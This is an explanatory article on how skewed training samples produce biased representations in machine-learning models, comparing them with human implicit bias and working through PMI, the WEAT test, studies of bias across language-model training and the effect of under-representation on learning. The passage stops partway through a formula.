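# Skewed training samples, biased learned representations and human implicit bias

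## Skewed samples, learned representations and the senses of bias

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples are always a small part of the world. If they give a skewed picture of a group, such as women or an ethnic minority, the program's behaviour towards that group can become skewed too, and researchers usually call the result algorithmic bias. Some psychologists similarly trace part of human prejudice, particularly the kind that people do not report when asked, to each person's limited and uneven experience of others. Whether algorithmic bias and this kind of prejudice have more in common than a name depends on what the terms in the comparison mean, starting with "sample" and "bias".

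### From photographs to numbers

Suppose a town's hospitals want software that uses a photograph of a staff member to estimate the probability that the person is a doctor rather than a nurse. The population is everyone the hospitals will use the software on, which is all the town's doctors and nurses. Photographing them all would take too long, so the developers collect pictures of 100 of them and label each with the person's job title. Those 100 labelled pictures are the training sample.

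The program has a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. It uses them to turn the brightness values of a photograph into a list of numbers, called a vector, and then to turn the vector into a probability, say 0.5 for "doctor". If the photograph is labeled "doctor", the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to bring the probability closer to 1. It repeats this for all the photographs many times, until the probabilities fit the labels about as well as they can.

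The vector in the middle is the representation, the program's internal code for that photograph. In a toy version it might have two entries, one that is high when the picture contains a stethoscope and one that is high when it contains a woman's face. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, and few of them match anything a person could name. Training sets the entries automatically, keeping whatever numbers help to separate doctors from nurses in these 100 pictures. If most of the women in the pictures happen to be nurses, a number that tracks gender helps to separate the two groups.

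Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the procedure as one expression. Training searches for the function f that minimizes the average of J(f(x), y) over the sample distribution P̂, where x is a photograph, y is its label and J is a penalty for a wrong answer. The hospitals care about the population distribution P, but P does not appear in the calculation, so training alone cannot correct for a difference between the two distributions.

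### Three senses of "bias"

In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used software that groups texts by their vocabulary to sort the abstracts of 6,520 AI articles on bias. The meanings of "bias" they found vary widely, and some of the articles treat it as a parameter to tune rather than a defect. Three senses matter for skewed samples.

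Statistical bias is a systematic departure from the true value. If a method gives the estimate θ̂ for a quantity whose true value is θ, its bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the average estimate over many repetitions minus the true value. If half the doctors in a town are women and ten doctors are drawn at random, about one draw in eighteen will contain two women or fewer by chance. The method is still unbiased, because the number of women averages five over many draws. A photographer who always visits the one ward where few women work has a biased method, because repeating the visits will not correct the shortage of women in the photographs. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, add in a footnote that statisticians apply the word to estimators, not to data, so "biased data" is loose shorthand for data that lead to biased estimates. Statistical bias is not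 always a fault. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers sometimes choose a biased estimator on purpose because its answers vary less from one small sample to the next.

Inductive bias, a different sense of the term, is the set of assumptions any learner needs to go beyond its examples. Infinitely many rules fit the same 100 photographs but disagree about the next one, so a learner needs some basis for preferring one rule, such as simplicity. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, defined bias in 1980 as any basis for such a choice "other than strict consistency with the instances".

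Human vision works in the same way, and Johnson (2024) uses it as her model case in *Varieties of Bias*. Shaded circles printed on a flat page look like bumps and hollows. The light reaching the eye is equally consistent with a bump, a hollow lit from the other side and a flat page, but people see one of these at once because the visual system works as if light came from above. The opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea creature, since light there often comes from below.

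Moral bias is unfair or stereotyped treatment of a group. Johnson illustrates it with Mary, an imaginary applicant to graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T, who has written books arguing that women are by nature worse at abstract thought, rejects her. Ms. O says she believes in equality but also rejects Mary, who somehow seems less suitable to her, for reasons she could not defend if questioned. MatGPT, a program trained on the records of past students who had successful careers, most of whom were men, rejects Mary too.

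Johnson defends a functional account of bias, on which all three move from scant evidence ("Mary is a woman") to a definite conclusion ("she is unsuitable"), just as vision moves from shading to depth. A bias is whatever leads from the evidence to the conclusion, and it is not bad by definition. On the philosopher Thomas Kelly's rival account, every bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, and so a failing. Johnson raises two cases that are difficult for Kelly's account. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm without being biased, while vision's assumption about light is a bias that seems to violate no norm. Whichever account is the better general theory, her cases are a good reason not to substitute one sense of "bias" for another.

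Something can be biased in one sense without being biased in another. The assumption about light is an inductive bias that makes vision accurate in daylight and wrongs nobody. Danks and London imagine a driverless car meant for use throughout the United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car learns local driving customs, so its model of American driving is statistically biased, but it need not treat any social group unfairly.

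For moral bias without statistical bias, there is a historical case in Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. In the 1880s American life insurers charged Black customers the same premium as white ones for two-thirds of the benefit. They cited census figures that showed higher mortality, which is unsurprising so soon after slavery. Activists, who won anti-discrimination laws in a number of Northern states, had two replies. One was that mortality could change. The other was that equal treatment was a matter of right even if it did not, and this reply grants the insurers their figures and still finds a wrong. (The insurers also held that the difference would last for ever, which no census could show, so their own conduct is not a pure example.)

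Anything that generalises has an inductive bias, so every program that learns has one. Other kinds of bias can occur without it. A bathroom scale that reads a kilo heavy has only a statistical bias. A club whose statutes exclude women treats them unfairly without estimating or inferring anything.

### Four kinds of skew

Suppose the town employs equal numbers of doctors and nurses, and half of each group are women. The table shows the counts a developer would get from 100 labelled photographs in different circumstances.

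| Case | Women doctors | Women nurses | Men doctors | Men nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample that matches the town | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Under-representation of women | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Skewed association through selection | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Distorted labelling | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Faithful record of a different, unequal town | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Under-representation means that a group supplies fewer examples than its share of the population on which the system will be used. Here women are half the staff but appear in only a tenth of the pictures. The sample doesn't link gender to job, since half of the women and half of the men in it are doctors, but it contains little information about women. Data gathered through smartphone apps can similarly under-represent poorer and older people. Suresh and Guttag report that ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled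 images, draws about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, which is badly out of proportion for any worldwide use. Their term "representation bias" is broader than under-representation. It also covers a group that makes up 5% of both the population and the sample, because 5% may still be too few to learn from.

With a skewed association, a count of women and men finds nothing wrong. Women supply 50 of the 100 pictures, but only 10 of them are doctors, where a matching sample would have 25. A picture agency whose editors like their doctors male and their nurses female could produce such a set. Sampling of this sort can create correlations between a group and some other characteristic that look very like the traces of historical injustice, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes. Past decisions also select. Mitchell and colleagues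 give the example of lenders, who find out whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. If they demanded more of applicants from one group, the borrowers from that group in their records will be untypically reliable. (One could also describe the agency's set as under-representing women doctors. The line between the two kinds of skew is firm only after somebody has decided which groups to count.)

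A sample can include the right people but portray or label them wrongly. In the table, the developers sampled their 100 staff fairly, but the labellers marked 15 of the women doctors as nurses and 15 of the men nurses as doctors. Even with correct labels, photographs can mislead if they show the men operating and the women holding a patient's hand. In practice, developers often use arrests as a measure of crime, which makes a heavily policed group look more criminal than it is. Bank records omit loans that people repaid to informal lenders, once common in immigrant communities, and so understate how reliably those borrowers repay.

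Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers to show why the difference matters. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles, so she adds pictures of women to the training data, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates. He also adds more women, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings have the same slant as the old ones.

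The remaining kind arises when data accurately record an unequal world. Redlining, the racial discrimination in American housing policy, shaped where people live, and an accurate register of addresses reflects its effects. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses this case to explain a distinction from Mitchell and colleagues. Societal bias is the difference between the world as it should be and the world as it is, and statistical bias is the difference between the world as it is and the data. Suresh and Guttag's example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the 500 largest American companies, so a page of results with 5% women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show more women.

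Suresh and Guttag also give a formal version. A function s selects people from the population, and two more, r and t, turn those people's real features and labels into recorded ones. Under-representation and skewed selection are faults of s. Distorted records are faults of r or t, so improving s does not fix them. Suresh and Guttag also assign historical injustice to r and t, which fits poorly with their own definition, under which it remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. It seems cleaner to say that when a record is faithful, all the functions work as they should and the problem is in the town being recorded.

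### One photo set, two towns

Three rows of the table have identical counts. Comparing the pictures with the labels might reveal distorted labelling, but it would not reveal the other two.

Suppose developers in two towns train a model on the same set of staff photographs, in which 20% of the doctors are women. They use the same training procedure and the same random starting values, so they end up with identical models. The sample is unrepresentative for town A, where half of the doctors are women, but not, in this respect, for town B, where 20% are. Developers can't find this difference by inspecting the photographs; they need the hospitals' staff registers.

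The towns are realistic. According to the OECD's *Doctors by age, gender and category*, women made up over 70% of doctors in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania in 2023 and around 25% in Japan and Korea, so one set of photographs could fit Japan and badly misrepresent Latvia. Chasalow and Levy conclude from their history of the term that "representative" can "rarely stand alone", because a sample is representative of some population, at some time and place. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) make the same point about finished models in *Algorithmic bias*. A program that predicts which students need support may be unbiased at one university and biased at another, even with the same code. The EU's AI Act similarly requires data for high-risk systems to reflect the particular environment in which people will use the systems, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page.

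Chance is a poor explanation for the 20% share of women in town A's sample. If the developers had drawn 50 doctors at random from a town where half the doctors are women, they would have got ten women or fewer in about one in 84,000 such samples. But this calculation depends on the town's true share, which again comes from outside the sample.

Suppose the pictures came from the agency that favours male doctors, and its selection matches town B only by chance. The sample is representative if the word means a proportionate match. But the statistician Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper did much to establish modern sampling, applied the word to the sampling method. By his definition the sample is not representative, because the agency might have supplied the same gender split for any town. The distinction matters because an accidental match on gender gives no assurance about age or ethnicity, which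 nobody has checked.

Suppose the rest of the counts are those in the table, and a photograph shows nothing useful except that the person is a woman. Town B's model then gives a 20% probability that she is a doctor. That is correct in town B but 30 points too low in town A, so the model is statistically biased in A and not in B, although its inductive bias is the same in both. Whether an algorithm can be biased apart from its data is a separate dispute, which Stinson (2025) tries to clarify in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*.

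The moral question depends on facts that the model does not contain, such as how town B came to have so few women doctors. As *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) argues, calling an unequal world biased requires a view about which inequalities are unjust, and a description of the world cannot provide that view by itself. If B's medical schools kept women out, Johnson's account gives a reason to call the model biased even though it is accurate. She describes a careful evaluator, Dr. R, who hides applicants' gender and judges them only by their test scores. She argues that if unequal access to test preparation explains both the women's lower scores and their exclusion by Dr. R's method, the method is gender-biased, even if it looks impartial.

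The other fact is how the hospitals use the number. Using it to plan changing rooms harms no one, but if guards use it to decide whose badge to check at the door of the operating theatre, they will stop women doctors more often than their male colleagues. The accuracy of the 20% doesn't answer those women's complaint. The model is unbiased as a description of town B, but it becomes morally biased when the hospitals let a true average decide how they treat a particular doctor, or when its use helps sustain an unjust exclusion. Danks and London describe developers who deliberately train on data that match the world they want, for example in a system that allocates health care. In town B, that would make the model statistically biased in order to make it morally acceptable.

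### Explicit and implicit bias in people

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of bias in people. Explicit bias is a preference or belief about a group that a person states when asked. Implicit bias is an association that shows in indirect tests or in behaviour, whether or not the person states it. Mr. T's bias against Mary is explicit and Ms. O's is implicit. The best-known indirect test is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. The test-taker sorts words or pictures that appear one at a time on a computer, pressing a left-hand or right-hand key as fast as she can. In a version about gender and work, she first practises on names, with men's names to the left and women's to the right, and then on words to do with career (left) or family (right). She then does a mixed task, pressing the left key for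 men's names and career words and the right key for women's names and family words. After practising the names with the sides swapped, she repeats the mixed task with women's names and career words on the same key. She has to correct any wrong answer before going on. Half of the test-takers do the two pairings in the opposite order, to even out the effect of practice. The score is the difference between her average reaction times in the two mixed tasks, divided by the standard deviation of her times across both. If she is faster when men's names share a key with career words, psychologists who use the test conclude that she associates men with career, but critics dispute this interpretation.

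## How models learn associations from co-occurrence

A program that learns from text also has associations in its representations of words, though it has no reaction times to measure. These associations come largely from co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand on a small example.

### From text to counts

To count how often words occur near each other, someone first has to define "near". A common choice is a context window, such as a word and the five words on either side of it. The program slides this window along the text and counts how often words appear in it together.

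Suppose a toy corpus, or body of text, has 10,000 windows. "Nurse" appears in 100 of them, "she" in 2,000 and "he" in 4,000, and no window contains both pronouns. Of the 100 windows with "nurse", 60 also contain "she", 20 contain "he" and 20 contain neither.

The counts of 60 and 20 understate the association, because "he" is twice as common as "she" in the corpus as a whole. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) allows for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

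PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

"Nurse" appears in 1% of the windows and "she" in 20%, so if the two words were independent, they would share 0.2% of the windows, which is 20. They share 60, three times as many, so their PMI is log₂(3) = 1.58. "Nurse" and "he" would share 40 windows if they were independent, but they share only 20, so their PMI is log₂(0.5) = −1. The two PMIs differ by 2.58 bits, where each bit stands for a doubling. This matches the sixfold difference between the share of "she" windows that contain "nurse" (3%) and the share of "he" windows that do (0.5%), since log₂(6) = 2.58.

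Now suppose that "visitor" also appears in 100 windows, 20 of them with "she" and 40 with "he". The raw counts favour "he" by two to one, but chance predicts exactly these counts, so the PMI is 0 for each pronoun. The corpus therefore contains no skewed association between gender and visiting. If it is meant to represent a population that is half female, it does under-represent women, but PMI does not measure that.

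PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a word appears in only four windows, one extra "he" can change its PMI by a full bit, and if it never appears with "he", the formula requires taking the logarithm of zero. Researchers often handle this by replacing every negative value with 0, which gives positive PMI. In the toy corpus, that would remove the information that "nurse" appears with "he" less often than chance predicts, and the gap would shrink to 1.58.

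### From counts to vectors

A word's PMI values, listed in a fixed order, already form a vector. Here are three invented ones, with an entry each for the context words "she", "he" and "hospital":

| Word | "she" | "he" | "hospital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1.58 | −1 | 3 |
| surgeon | −1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| aunt | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. "Nurse" and "surgeon" score 0.61 because both often appear with "hospital", while "surgeon" and "aunt" score −0.35. "Nurse" and "aunt" score 0.53 because both often appear with "she", though nothing in the table shows that they ever share a window. This effect is called second-order co-occurrence.

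Real vocabularies contain millions of words, so full rows would be too long. Programs learn much shorter vectors instead. Word2vec, a popular method from 2013, does this without writing out the table. It starts by giving each word two short vectors of random numbers, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. When "nurse" appears near "she", the program adjusts the numbers to raise the dot product of the word vector for "nurse" and the context vector for "she". It then pairs "nurse" with n words drawn at random, common words more often than rare ones, and lowers those dot products.

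The dot product comes to estimate the log odds that a pair came from the text rather than from the random draw. In the toy corpus, "nurse" and "she" are a real pair 60 times and a random pair about 20n times, so the odds are 3/n. For "nurse" and "he", the counts are 20 and about 40n, so the odds are 0.5/n. The logarithm of each is the PMI minus log n. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that this holds generally. Because log n is the same for every pair, it cancels out of any comparison, and the vectors keep the 2.58-bit difference between "she" and "he".

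The match is only approximate in practice. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words, while real vectors have a few hundred. GloVe, another common method, fits the dot product of two words' vectors, plus an adjustable constant for each word, to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. The constants can account for how common each word is, so *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) treats both methods as closely related to the PMI table.

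### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017, turned the IAT into a test for word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, such as men's names X and women's names Y, and two sets of attribute words, such as career words A and family words B. Each name w gets a score for how much closer it is to career than to family:

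s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two sets of names:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the names

A permutation test then measures how often randomly dividing the same names into two equal halves would produce a larger difference. With eight names of each gender, there are 12,870 possible divisions.

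Caliskan and her co-authors applied the test to GloVe vectors that the method's developers had already trained on 840 billion words from the web. They used word lists from published IAT studies so they could report their effect sizes alongside those found in people.

| Association | People (IAT) | Word vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
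| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

They also found harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and racial associations, such as European-American names with pleasant words. Word2vec vectors from Google News gave significant results on all the same tests. To show how such associations could cause harm, they describe a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word's vector is. The program would rate a review higher if the actor's name were European-American instead of African-American.

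Across 50 occupations, how strongly a job's word vector was associated with female terms also correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women in 2015. This correlation shows only that the jobs fall in roughly the right order, not that the text accurately records an unequal labour market. It would be just as high if web text mentioned women too rarely in every job by the same proportion.

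The "subjects" in a WEAT are words, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, so the 1.81 in the table does not mean that the vectors are more than twice as biased as people. The standard deviation in the formula describes how much names differ from one another, and the p-value concerns the division of the names, not a sample of people. The WEAT score, d, also does not measure how strong an association is. If every man's name leaned towards career by only 0.001 and every woman's name leaned towards family by the same amount, d would be 2, the maximum. Because the formula uses only differences, a high score cannot show whether men's names are close to career words or women's names are far from them.

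WEAT has also drawn technical criticism. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size doesn't guarantee statistical significance, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The test's resemblance to the IAT can also mislead, because a corpus contains both opinions that writers state openly and associations they would disown. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT measures their combined effect. Finally, WEAT examines vectors rather than behavior, and Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) warn in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that scores of this type may not correlate strongly with what a system does when people use it.

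### Pictures without labels

Models can learn associations from co-occurrence in pictures as well as in text. Photographs of men contain more ties and suits, and photographs of women contain more flowers, so a program trained on pictures can learn these associations. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested two programs trained on the pictures in ImageNet. iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learns to give similar vectors to two distorted versions of the same picture. Both were trained without ImageNet's labels, so their associations could not have come from prejudiced labelling.

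Steed and Caliskan put the programs' image vectors into the WEAT formulas and tried to replicate 15 associations known from people. Eight matched the human result at the usual 5% significance level in at least one of the two programs. Chance would produce one or two such matches on average, so chance alone doesn't explain the overall result. Both programs associated men with career and women with family (effect sizes 0.62 and 0.74), and white people with tools and Black people with weapons.

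The seven failures are harder to interpret. Steed and Caliskan attribute them to small samples, since each of these tests had only four to nine pictures per group. That is plausible, but one of the weapons tests succeeded with six per group. In the test that paired European-American and African-American faces with pleasant and unpleasant pictures, both programs' scores were in the opposite direction to the human score, although not significantly.

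iGPT associated men with science (0.44), but SimCLRv2 did not (−0.10), even though both had learned from ImageNet. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) similarly found that image models can show opposite biases after training on the same data, and concluded that the co-occurrence of objects cannot be the only cause. The training method evidently affects which patterns in the data a program learns.

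### Changing the text and retraining

A match between a model's associations and people's associations, or between a model's associations and labour statistics, is only a correlation. To show that the training data cause the model's associations, researchers have to change the data, keep the training method the same and see whether the associations change.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how individual articles affected bias in word vectors trained on twenty years of the *New York Times*. GloVe vectors trained on the full archive associated men with science and women with the arts, with an average effect size of 1.14. Retraining without each article in turn would have taken far too long, so they derived a formula that estimates how much the effect size would change if a given article were missing. They then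 removed the articles with the largest estimated influence, trained new vectors on the rest, and repeated this with several random starts.

Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the association. The estimated changes correlated almost perfectly with the measured ones (r² of at least 0.985). Across all the experiments by Brunet's team, which also covered a small version of Wikipedia and a second association, removing targeted sets of articles changed the effect size significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for randomly chosen sets. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association in GloVe, less than 1% of the archive, also reduced the effect size in word2vec, another training method, from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors still solved word analogies as well as before, so the removal had not simply damaged them.

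Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. A list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men, strengthened the association, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so they affected the association through second-order co-occurrence.

The figure of 0.07% is less alarming than it sounds because a few articles can greatly shift a rare word's vector, and therefore the average. Many of the influential articles contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy, and "hers" and "astronomy" were the rarest words in their WEAT lists. The experiment shows that the measured association depends on the text, but not that the other 99.93% of the newspaper is neutral about women and science.

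In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had each language model complete 2,000 sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify the results as positive, neutral or negative. For three families of older models, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 83% higher after "They are". When the researchers trained the models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, these figures rose to 361% and 550%.

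Partisan tweets differ from ordinary text in many ways, so this result alone doesn't show which difference caused the bias. Hu's team therefore retrained a small model, GPT-2, on edited versions of the tweets. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences and half of the negative "they" sentences made little difference. Removing all of them lowered the bias to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, even though partisans had also written the remaining tweets. The bias therefore seems to have come more from the pairing of pronouns with sentiment than from the surrounding political content. The experiment tested bias between "us" and "them" in general, not bias about any particular ethnic group or gender.

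### From word vectors to language models

Today's chatbots are built on language models, which first learn by predicting the next word or piece of a word in trillions of words of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the next word in a sentence about a nurse must be "she" or "he". In the toy corpus, 60 of the 80 "nurse" windows with a pronoun have "she". A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 1 bit. Giving "she" 75% lowers the average to 0.81 bits, the minimum possible. Training therefore moves the model towards 75%, the proportion in the text.

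This proportion is closely related to PMI:

log₂ P(c | w) = PMI(w, c) + log₂ P(c)

The probability of a pronoun given "nurse" combines the association between the two words with how common the pronoun is overall. That matters for "visitor", whose PMI was 0 for both pronouns. A model that follows the text will still write "he" about visitors twice as often as "she". Next-word training thus absorbs the general shortage of women in a corpus as well as the skewed associations, whereas PMI subtracts it. (Levy and Goldberg found the same contrast among word-vector methods, one of which fits this conditional probability instead of PMI.)

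A real language model uses all the earlier text, not just one word, so its vector for "nurse" varies from sentence to sentence. Researchers don't yet know how well simple co-occurrence counts predict the behaviour of such a complex model. The leading companies don't publish their training text, so researchers study the question using open models.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers released the training text and copies of the models saved at many points during training. They tested the models on pairs of stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences, such as a sentence that calls Italians lazy and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they recorded which sentence the model assigned a higher probability and used a sample of that model's training text to calculate whether the stereotyped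 word had the higher PMI. They then correlated the two results, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

There was no correlation before training, when the models' weights were random. From step 2,000 onwards, about a thousandth of the way through OLMo 2's initial training, it was positive and significant in both families. It grew while the models became competent at predicting ordinary text, which fits the idea that models learn stereotypes and grammar through the same process. The correlation mostly remained after post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour as a chatbot.

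Yahia and colleagues also scrambled the models' vector for the group word ("Italy", say), which weakened the preference for the stereotype, and then restored single internal states to see which ones brought the preference back. In the post-trained model, states copied from the version before post-training worked about as well as the model's own. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) uses a technique that splits a model's internal vectors into features a person can interpret. In a small model trained on a compact historical corpus, such features reflected the social patterns of that corpus.

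The associations a model learns depend partly on its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, as well as on the training text itself. When Yahia's team compared ten versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in their seed, the overall stereotype score varied by about 4 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. The largest model the team tested had 13 billion weights, so extending the results to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots is an inference, although those models also learn by predicting the next word.

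Models also learn from the text used in post-training. Thaler and colleagues counted male and female words near the names of 220 occupations in the training text of an earlier model, OLMo 7B. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, far fewer than one would expect from American employment figures. The base model had learned only from this text, and when it wrote about the same occupations, the share of women in its output correlated strongly with the share in the text. Two versions with post-training mentioned women much more often, and one over-represented them in most occupations. The sentences used in the first stage of post-training were more balanced than the original text, with female words making up 39% of the gendered words.

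The newer OLMo 3 shows a similar shift. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked it for stories about people whose job and education they specified but whose gender they did not. Each stage of post-training made the model more likely to write the person as a woman. In most jobs, except those most heavily dominated by men, women ended up as a larger share of the characters than of American workers in that job. Thaler's team found the same pattern in OLMo 7B, where post-training raised the share of women in most occupations, but least in those traditionally associated with men.

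## Why under-represented groups are served worse

A training sample can harm a group through skewed associations, but it can also do so by containing too few of the group's members, even if the associations aren't skewed. Models tend to make more mistakes about such groups, mainly because training minimizes the average error across the whole sample.

### What the average hides

Suppose one group makes up 95% of a training sample and another makes up 5%, and training can arrive at either of two rules.

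| Rule | Errors on the majority | Errors on the minority | Average over the sample | Average with equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 21% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Rule A's average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, which is lower than B's, so training selects A even though it is wrong about two in five members of the minority. If the two groups were weighted equally, B's average error would be far lower than A's. With these error rates, A has the lower average whenever the minority makes up less than 7.9% of the sample.

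If the minority is also 5% of the population, rule A makes fewer mistakes overall than rule B, and the objection to A is about who bears those mistakes. But if the minority is 30% of the population, and therefore badly under-represented in the sample, A will be wrong about 13.4% of people and B about 5%, so A is worse even on average error.

The example leaves out a possible rule C that errs on 2% of the majority and 5% of the minority. Its average error would be 2.15%, so training for the lowest average would select it over both A and B. A small share of the sample therefore hurts a group only if reducing the group's errors increases the majority's, or if training fails to find a rule that works well for both.

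### The majority's head start

For each example, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which lists how fast the penalty would change with each weight. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average penalty. Suppose that, out of 100 examples, each of the 95 majority examples pulls a weight up by one unit and each of the five minority examples pulls it down by one. The net pull is 90 units upwards, so the weight rises and the model gets worse on the minority.

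An example pulls less on a weight as the model's error on that example shrinks. Once the 95 majority examples pull by only 0.05 units each, their total is 4.75, which is less than the minority's five units. The weight starts to move back only then, and it soon stops if the majority's errors return. Whether the minority ever catches up depends on whether the model has other weights that can handle minority examples separately.

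*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports on networks that sort examples into a common class and a rare one (a class is a label, such as "doctor"). Early in training, the networks put nearly everything in the common class, and their accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% before it rose.

A network also learns to tell common classes apart before it learns to tell rare ones apart. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. The network could distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. Giving more weight to the rare digits' examples eliminated this order.

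To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified network in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its singular value, which measures how much of the variation in the labels the distinction accounts for. If each common digit has R times as many examples as each rare one, the singular value for telling common digits apart is √R times the value for telling rare digits apart. With R = 10, learning to tell the rare digits apart should take about 3.2 times as long as learning to tell the common ones apart. In the real network, it took 4.6 times as long.

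The same reasoning applies to the hospital sample with 90 pictures of men and ten of women. If some detail of dress distinguishes women doctors from women nurses but doesn't help classify the men, only the ten pictures of women help train the weights that detect it, so the network will probably learn it late.

Sometimes a network never learns to tell rare classes apart. Fang, He and colleagues gave an early mathematical account of this in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), which studied the last layer of an image network. This layer has one vector for each class and scores a picture by the dot product of each vector with the picture's representation. Developers usually add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which in effect limits the total length of the vectors. The researchers found that beyond a certain imbalance between common and rare classes, the average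 training loss is lowest when the vectors of all the rare classes are identical. The network then gives every rare class the same probability, whatever the picture shows. They called this minority collapse and also observed it in two standard types of image network. With weaker weight decay, the collapse occurs only at a larger imbalance.

### The stereotypical predictor

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of the majority's head start. It splits the average penalty into L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority's examples and L₀ from the minority's. Both parts are sums divided by the size of the whole sample, so L₀ is small if the minority is small. A stereotypical predictor is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of L₁ is zero, so training on the majority's examples alone could stop there. A representative predictor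 is a setting at which the gradient of L is zero.

In their main theorem, τ is an upper limit on the gradient and curvature of L₀, and therefore on the minority's influence, while δ is the least curvature of L₁ near the points where its gradient vanishes. If τ is small enough compared with δ, every stereotypical predictor has exactly one representative partner within a distance of 4τ/δ. The two are therefore closer when the minority is smaller. Bachoc's team also proves that outside small regions around the stereotypical predictors, any small training step that lowers L also lowers L₁. Training improves the majority's results from almost any starting point, while the minority's may improve or worsen.

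The paper's simplest example has a single weight x. The majority's loss is L₁ = x²/2, and the minority's is L₀ = s(x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1, with s = 0.01 to represent a small minority. The stereotypical predictor, x = 0, minimizes L₁ alone. The representative predictor, x = s/(1 + s), or about 0.0099, minimizes L₁ + L₀. If training starts at x = −2 with a typical small step size of 0.01, it takes about 525 steps to reach 0. It takes about 230 more steps to cover 90% of the remaining 0.0099, because the gradient shrinks as x approaches the minimum.

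The general result is a lower bound on this extra training. If Λ is the greatest curvature of L along the way, reducing the distance between the stereotypical and representative predictors to a fraction ε of its original size takes a further time of at least

(1/Λ) × log(1/ε)

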